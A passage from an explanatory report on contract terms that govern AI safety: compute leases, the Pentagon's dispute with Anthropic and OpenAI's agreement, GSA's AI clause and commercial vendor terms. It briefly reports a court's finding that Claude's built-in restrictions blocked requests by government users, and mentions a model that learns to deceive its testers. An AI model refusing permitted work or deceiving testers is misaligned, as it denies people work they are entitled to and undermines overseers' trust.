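| SpaceX, 1 June | $1.25 billion a month | On 90 days' notice, after three months |
| Anthropic, 26 October | About $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

Anthropic expected to receive the last of the capacity in December 2026 and could spend up to $120.5 billion in total. SpaceX can't use the ordinary right to cancel until the fixed periods end, so a harm clause might be its only way to take the chips back early, apart from whatever rights the contract gives it over unpaid bills and other breaches.

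SpaceX has also come to rely on the rent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. By late November SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). It could find other tenants in a compute shortage, but replacing one that pays $3 billion a month would take time. If SpaceX borrows against its data centres, its lenders will also want that rent to continue.

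Anthropic is arranging alternatives to SpaceX's compute. In July it announced up to two gigawatts of capacity using AMD chips, with the first half due in early 2027. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but expected the opposite to happen (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

### What standard cloud terms allow

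Ordinary cloud customers accept the provider's published terms. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, has an acceptable use policy that bars customers from using its services to break the law, commit fraud, violate other people's rights, attack computer systems, or encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm. Its standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, or could expose AWS to liability. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Microsoft and Google publish broadly similar lists of forbidden uses. A large AI developer will usually negotiate its own contract, which may give it more protection.

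These rules cover what a customer does to other people, such as using rented servers to run a fraud or break into a bank. They fit much less well when a developer trains a model that *could* help someone make a biological weapon, because the training is generally lawful and has not yet hurt anyone. AWS might argue that such a model poses a security risk to third parties, but that would stretch a phrase that seems meant for threats such as malware. The large providers also have conduct rules for AI, but these mostly concern how customers use the provider's own AI products and largely don't cover a developer that rents bare servers to train its own model.

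Providers also have trouble finding out what customers do with their computing power. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they promise not to look at the customer's data, and businesses would not store secrets with them otherwise. In both of the best-known cases where a provider cut off a customer, the decision depended on information from outside the provider.

### Amazon and Parler

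Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend Parler's service the next day because Parler could not reliably remove posts that encouraged violence. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of such posts. It had been raising the problem since November, after receiving reports about posts that any user of the site could read.

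Parler sued at once, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January a federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract also let Amazon act immediately when a customer's content broke its rules. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. It had reportedly paid Amazon about $300,000 a month, while AWS's revenue in 2020 was about $45 billion.

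### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had said in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms.

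Microsoft then ordered a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, said the reviewers did not look at the customer's content and relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and internal messages. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for the military, so the decision also helped its relations with staff.

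The ministry remained a customer, and Microsoft kept providing it with cybersecurity services. The Associated Press had earlier reported a three-year contract worth $133 million, or about $44 million a year, compared with Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved its data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

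Both providers gave up very little money, and both acted on conduct that journalists or the public could describe plainly. A developer that skips a safety test would be harder to catch, because the evidence would be in its own files, and its business might be worth billions of dollars a year to its supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also put their own investments at risk by cutting off the developers they back. Microsoft's partial suspension is still a useful example of a milder remedy.

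### Cloud providers as checkpoints

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes that governments use this power. It argues that compute providers could secure their customers' models, keep records of large users, verify what those users report, and help enforce the law by limiting access. Providers would check the identity of anyone buying enough compute to train a frontier model. They could estimate the size of a training run from billing and technical data they already collect, without reading the customer's code. The government would set the rules, so the supplier would not be the sole judge.

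Size is only a rough guide to danger, though, and a developer can split its work among several providers or build its own data centre. The scheme would do more to help a government identify who is training a large model than to help it judge whether the model is safe.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers that trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train the most powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom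 vetoed it. The narrower law that California passed in 2025, SB 53, puts safety duties on developers but not on their compute suppliers.

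## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

A usage restriction binds the customer, so the AI vendor has to enforce it. That is hard when the customer runs classified networks and has powers no private company has. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could use Claude. The department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the standard and relied on technical controls to protect its limits.

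### A restriction Anthropic could not check

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military was already using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners agreed to a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

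This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the Northern District of California. Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

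The restriction therefore gave Anthropic no means of finding out about a breach, which is one of the five working parts of a safety clause. Anthropic would have had to hear about a breach from a partner, a journalist or the department itself.

Anthropic came closest to enforcing the policy when one of its executives asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Asking is about the least a vendor can do to check on a customer, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

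### From the memo to the designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to buy AI services.

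Amodei gave separate reasons for each restriction. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law would not help with that problem.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military's partners, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered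 to help the department move to another vendor.

Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

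Anthropic stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it, and it estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A private customer that dislikes a usage restriction can buy from another company, but the department could also scare away Anthropic's other customers.

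### The California judgment

On 27 August Lin held that the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation were all unlawful. The designation before her rested on section 3252, a 2010 military procurement provision. It covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add harmful functions to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

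By then the department had stopped defending its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic's lack of control over deployed models had made its restriction hard to enforce, but now helped show that the company was not a saboteur.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions themselves had been in place for two years, during which the department had praised Claude and given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and it conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

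None of this gave Anthropic a right to its preferred terms. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If Hegseth had quietly let the agreement lapse and bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

Hegseth had also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military supply during an active conflict. The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United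 States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority read the 2018 act as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

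The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had given this kind of evidence little weight. The incident the government kept raising in her court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

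On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also accepted that the department could hear Anthropic's objections after excluding the company, because it needed to act quickly. Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth had declined to reconsider on 3 June.

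Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. Because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", she took it to require deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not write the act to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority is right, a vendor that insists on a usage restriction risks this designation, which is much worse than losing the sale. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

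| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential term |
| When Anthropic was entitled to a hearing | Before the measures | Afterwards was soon enough |
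| Outcome | Measures unlawful | Exclusion stands |

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because the 2018 act has a broader definition. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, since both courts relied heavily on Michael's reasoning and drew opposite conclusions from it. But each court ruled on a separate decision by Hegseth, so both judgments can stand for now. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling lifts the government-wide ban and lets those contractors do unrelated business with Anthropic.

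On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

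If Anthropic wins in court, the ruling might come too late to restore its Pentagon business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### Who should set limits on military use

The government's main argument is that the elected president and Congress answer to voters for how the country fights, and a software vendor does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

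Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers to approve one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary must balance that risk against the risks of using AI too freely.

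This argument is persuasive against a vendor that intervenes during an operation, or that tightens its terms once the military depends on its product. It is weaker against a restriction the department knew about when it bought the product. Accountable officials approved Claude for sensitive work while both restrictions were in force. Anthropic also had no practical veto, since it could not block any use of Claude, and Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors. But if every capable vendor insisted on the same restriction, private companies would in effect set military policy, and the government would have a much stronger complaint.

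### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes what the company calls the relevant language of its contract. OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

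The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Hegseth had wanted this clause. The limits that follow mostly repeat rules the department already has to obey.

The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not bar the system from directing it. The contract also cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment. The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same authorities.

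For intelligence work, the department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, an executive order and its own directives. The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which suggests that constrained monitoring is acceptable. It also forbids domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it.

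Critics of such clauses object that the meaning of "lawful" changes whenever the law does. Congress can amend a statute, a president can rewrite an executive order, and the department can revise its own directives. The department could therefore loosen part of its obligation, much as a developer could if it promised to follow its safety framework "as amended from time to time".

OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes to those rules would not loosen its restrictions. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version, but it gives no date for "applicable law", "Department policy" or the "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence. Another clause may fix the versions of these too, but OpenAI has not published one.

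Even freezing the legal standard would not address Anthropic's objection that existing law is too permissive for what AI can do. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy location records from a data broker and use a model to reconstruct the movements of millions of people.

OpenAI and the department partly closed that gap on 2 March by adding a term on surveillance. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. This is the published term closest to Anthropic's restriction, because it appears to prohibit some uses that the law allows. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still cause disputes when analysts pick up information about Americans during a foreign investigation. The department could also take the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws",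 to mean that the limit is no stricter than the law.

OpenAI reports that the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The wording OpenAI quotes does not include that assurance. The March additions did not change the weapons clause.

### Whether technical controls protect more

OpenAI relies more on its control of the system than on the contract's wording. It provides the model only through the cloud, with safety software it runs itself, and not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only access makes it harder to use the model in such a weapon, but a weapon with a good data link might take instructions from a distant server, and a model in the cloud could still choose targets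 for other systems to attack.

OpenAI can also run and update classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. Anthropic had no comparable way to detect such uses. However, a classifier might detect that someone is analysing phone records but be unable to identify whose records they are or what legal authority covers the search. OpenAI's engineers and safety researchers with security clearances could help supply that context, but the published terms do not specify what these staff may inspect or whether they may stop anything. Secrecy rules would probably prevent them from telling the public what they saw.

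OpenAI still has a good case that its controls add something Anthropic's agreement lacked. A vendor that can see some of what its customer does can better enforce even a loose restriction than a vendor that sees nothing. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the department's business, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

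These controls are also a legal risk for OpenAI. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that a vendor's choices might deny the military a working model. OpenAI keeps full discretion over safety software that runs while the military is using the system, whereas Anthropic could not change Claude Gov after delivery. The department agreed to OpenAI's controls and has no evident reason to object now. If it later objected, the majority's reading of the 2018 act would seem to apply to OpenAI at least as well as to Anthropic.

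According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on. If this requirement extends to classifiers, OpenAI might need the department's permission to tighten its own safeguards.

OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract, which it says it could do if the department violated the terms, "as with any contract". But federal contracts usually favor the government on this point. The government can normally terminate for its own convenience, while the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms, but it has not published the termination clause.

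Even a clear right to terminate could be hard to use against the Pentagon. In the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. OpenAI would also have to show, probably with classified evidence, that the department had broken the contract, and then give up a large customer.

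## Safety terms in civilian government purchasing of AI

The Pentagon negotiated usage restrictions with one vendor at a time, but civilian agencies buy much of their software on standard terms. A government can therefore add a safety term to thousands of contracts at once by changing those terms. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for other agencies, proposed such a clause for AI on 6 March 2026, a week after Anthropic's Pentagon deadline expired. GSA rewrote the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, twice before it took effect in October.

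### How one clause enters thousands of contracts

GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue of suppliers that have already agreed terms with the government, so agencies can order from it without negotiating a new contract each time. When GSA wants to change the terms, it issues a "refresh" for new suppliers and sends existing ones a mass modification. This keeps the terms uniform across contracts that began at different times, according to McCarter & English's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* (2025).

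The modification changes a contract, so the supplier has to agree to it. But the law firm Bradley (2026) warned suppliers that they would have 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their contracts. A reseller that depends on federal orders could not hold out for better terms, though a leading AI developer might.

The clause can also affect developers that have never contracted with GSA. Under the March draft, a company selling to the government would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, so it would have needed matching promises from the provider. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

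### What the March draft would have done to refusals

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and overrode any conflicting vendor terms.

Suppose an agency wanted to carry out a lawful bulk analysis of people's social media posts, but the vendor's usage policy forbade it. The draft would have overridden the policy and probably required the vendor to switch off any filter that blocked the requests. But it exempted vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces, so a refusal trained into the model could have survived. This would have given vendors a reason to train their restrictions into their models,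 where the government would have found them hardest to remove.

The ban on refusals extended beyond politically contested uses. Developers also filter out requests for help with biological weapons, often because their own safety frameworks call for it. Those frameworks are largely voluntary, so an agency could have argued that the filters were discretionary too. A federal biodefence laboratory might well have a lawful reason to make such requests. The same draft nonetheless required vendors to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened their "safety guardrails".

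Contractors had many other objections to the draft. Pullin and colleagues list its broad scope, its ban on foreign components (including open-source ones), the unlimited licence, and GSA's use of an informal process to make a large change. The contractors' association CGP (2026) complained that the clause could cover AI features embedded in ordinary commercial tools, which would reduce the number of willing vendors and raise prices.

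*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that on 19 March GSA extended the comment period at industry's request and took the clause out of the next refresh. The refresh after that, released on 4 June, also omitted the clause. GSA had told suppliers that it would not respond formally to their comments, so it is hard to know how much the ban on refusals contributed to the delay. The revised draft of 17 June dropped both the ban and the "any lawful" licence.

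### The two drafts compared

| Term | 6 March | 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
| Vendor's own policies | The system may not refuse because of them | No such ban |
| Documentation | On request, existing documents on how the system works, its known biases and its limits | The vendor may withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets |
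| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency | Unchanged |
| Notice and cure | None | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause |
| Cost of termination | The vendor pays reasonable decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract over biased AI | The same, up to a cap set by the contracting officer |

The June licence gave vendors more protection, though an agency could still write a broad purpose into an order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes, however, that the licence covered only commercially available features. A vendor could therefore argue that those features came with its usual safeguards.

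The duty to report incidents is of limited use for AI safety because the March draft took its definition of an incident from a 2014 information-security law. That law mainly covers threats to government data and computer systems, so the definition fits a stolen database much better than a model that has learned to deceive its testers.

Both drafts made the vendor pay decommissioning costs for one failing, political bias. A July 2025 executive order allows agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The March draft called for vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, while the stricter June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. Neither draft made vendors pay similar costs for weakening their safeguards against dangerous misuse.

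### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final text in a memo updated on 28 September. The agency used a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says GSA scheduled the clause for the 6 November refresh of the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA can still rescind the deviation, or replace it with a formal rule after another round of comments.

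The GSA's AI acquisition policy drops most of the earlier drafts' language about unbiased AI. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask it for facts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that officials could still use the new wording to pressure a vendor politically, but had less room to do so than under the drafts.

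The term most relevant to safety requires a vendor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that reduces a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. The vendor does not need the government's consent to make the change, and it initially decides whether the change is material. Even so, few investment or supply agreements made public so far give a counterparty a right to be told that a developer has loosened its safeguards.

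The government may run automated tests of the model, including tests for safety, so it does not have to rely entirely on the vendor's word. It may also suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. An agency no longer has to prove a breach, but the new right, like SpaceX's right to cancel its lease with Anthropic, is not tied to safety.

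### What the White House memos require

GSA based its first draft on memo M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to tell agencies what to put in AI contracts. Most of the memo's terms protect the government as a buyer. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also avoid depending on one vendor, for example by securing the right to move their data elsewhere, and should prefer American AI.

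A companion memo, M-25-21, contains most of the protections for the public. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A model that screens disability claims would probably qualify. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and ensure that a human can intervene. If the system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

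These duties fall on the agency, and its chief AI officer can waive them for a particular system. Under M-25-22, agencies are to write contracts that let them meet the duties, so the vendor mainly has to supply information and access for testing. This could protect a claimant from a faulty decision, but it would do little to stop a developer's model from helping a third party attack a power grid.

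OMB added a third memo, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out the executive order on unbiased AI. It did not replace M-25-22. M-26-04 requires agencies buying an LLM to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, and a way for users to report bad outputs. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, so it may include safety test results, but the memo is meant to help agencies judge truthfulness and neutrality.

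### The European model clauses

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI require more of suppliers, but no authority has to use them. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set of clauses for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for others.

Under the full set, the supplier must run a risk management system throughout the contract. The supplier has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the AI system before delivery. It must also provide technical documentation and instructions for use, and build the AI system to keep logs. The buyer may audit the supplier's compliance, which is a stronger right than asking for documents the supplier already has.

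The AI Act already imposes many of the same duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, but a contract lets the buyer pursue a breach without waiting for a regulator. The lighter set of clauses may change a supplier's obligations more, because the Act requires much less of the systems those clauses cover. The model clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract, so a city that attached them to a contract with weak remedies could do little if the supplier broke its detailed promises.

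The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, such as hiring or deciding on benefits. It regulates the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and the model contract clauses follow the rules for high-risk systems. A city buying a hiring tool could therefore demand proof that the tool treats applicants fairly, but the standard wording would not entitle it to the developer's tests of whether the underlying model could help someone make biological weapons.

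### Whether agencies can check and enforce

An agency has to know which AI it uses before it can enforce safety terms. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Agencies may keep better records now, but they also use far more AI.

The GSA clause has been mandatory for less than two months, hardly long enough to produce an enforcement record. It does make some breaches more likely to be detected. Automated tests are easy to repeat, and an agency can run them on the version of the system its staff use. Vendors must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. But testing outputs would not reveal that a developer had skipped an internal safety review, and a vendor that had hidden one breach might not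 report another.

A financial penalty tied to the price of an order is weak when the vendor charges almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 for a year, hoping to win users. The final GSA clause caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, which is 25 cents on a $1 order. The vendor would care much more about losing access to federal staff, or about other customers learning the reason.

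The president's order to stop using Claude showed how quickly civilian agencies can drop a vendor, but it gave other vendors no reason to be more careful about safety.

### Whether the terms reach training

GSA's final clause covers how developers train models, requiring reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" an LLM to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The June draft went further and listed training data and fine-tuning among the ways a vendor might introduce ideological content. A buyer can evidently put conditions on training when it cares enough about the result. GSA has done so to promote accuracy and political neutrality, but has not asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

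The final text also lets some developers stay outside the clause, because it passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Industry had asked for this limit, and Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". If a cloud company runs a developer's model entirely on its own servers, the developer may never handle the data. The cloud company would have to tell the government about weaker guardrails, but would need a separate agreement with the developer to learn about them.

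The government's right to test has a similar limit. The March draft described tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would miss a more powerful model that a developer uses only in-house. The draft also asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, but the developer could already have released the new model to everyone else. To make this a safety covenant, GSA would have to require the evaluation before any release, and it would need enough bargaining power to make a developer delay its commercial release for a federal order.

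## Business customers' contracts with AI vendors

The GSA could write its own AI clause because it buys for much of the federal government. A private company that wants to use Claude, GPT or Gemini usually starts from the vendor's standard terms and often accepts them with a click. Those terms contain many safety rules, but nearly all of the rules bind the customer rather than the vendor.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement and Google Cloud's mid-2025 terms give customers broadly similar protection. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement, which took effect in January 2026, appears to keep the main limits on OpenAI's liability, based on extracts and a summary from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors online terms.

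| Main terms | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | Will obey the laws that apply to providing it | Will work largely as its documentation describes | Will obey the laws that apply to providing it |
| Claims by outsiders that the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
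| Main exceptions to the cap | Covered claims by outsiders | The same, plus gross negligence and wilful misconduct | The same, plus fraud and infringement of the customer's intellectual property |
| Right to inspect | None | A copy of security audit reports, once a year | None |
| Notice of changes to the service | None | If an update materially reduces what it can do | 12 months before discontinuing it |
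| Vendor's safety framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### What the vendors promise

A warranty can cover a product's quality as well as a statement of fact, but Anthropic warrants little more than its authority to sign the contract. It supplies Claude "as is" and does not promise accurate answers or uninterrupted service. Google also disclaims any promise about either.

OpenAI's warranty is stronger because it covers documentation that OpenAI gives the customer or makes public. Suppose OpenAI states in a published report that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with malware, but the model complies with most of them. A customer could argue that the report is documentation and that the service does not match it. That argument would be much harder to make about OpenAI's safety framework, which mostly describes how the company will behave.

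Anthropic and Google promise in their contracts with business customers to obey the law, which might indirectly commit them to following their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Anthropic broke its framework, a customer could claim that it had also broken the contract. But an arbitrator would first have to accept that SB 53 is a law "applicable to the provision" of the service, and the claim would not cover Anthropic's separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

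Customers would have trouble relying on anything else the vendors publish about safety. Google's terms rule out any remedy based on statements outside the contract, and the other two agreements replace earlier understandings between the parties. OpenAI incorporates several of its policies into its agreement, including its usage policies, but not its safety framework.

### Who pays when an outsider sues

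An indemnity is a promise to pay for a third party's claim against the other side of the contract. If a photographer sues a company for publishing an AI-generated image that copies the photographer's work, the vendor may have to defend the company and pay the damages. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw this protection if the customer ignored the filtering or safety features OpenAI provided, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Anthropic and Google have their own exclusions.

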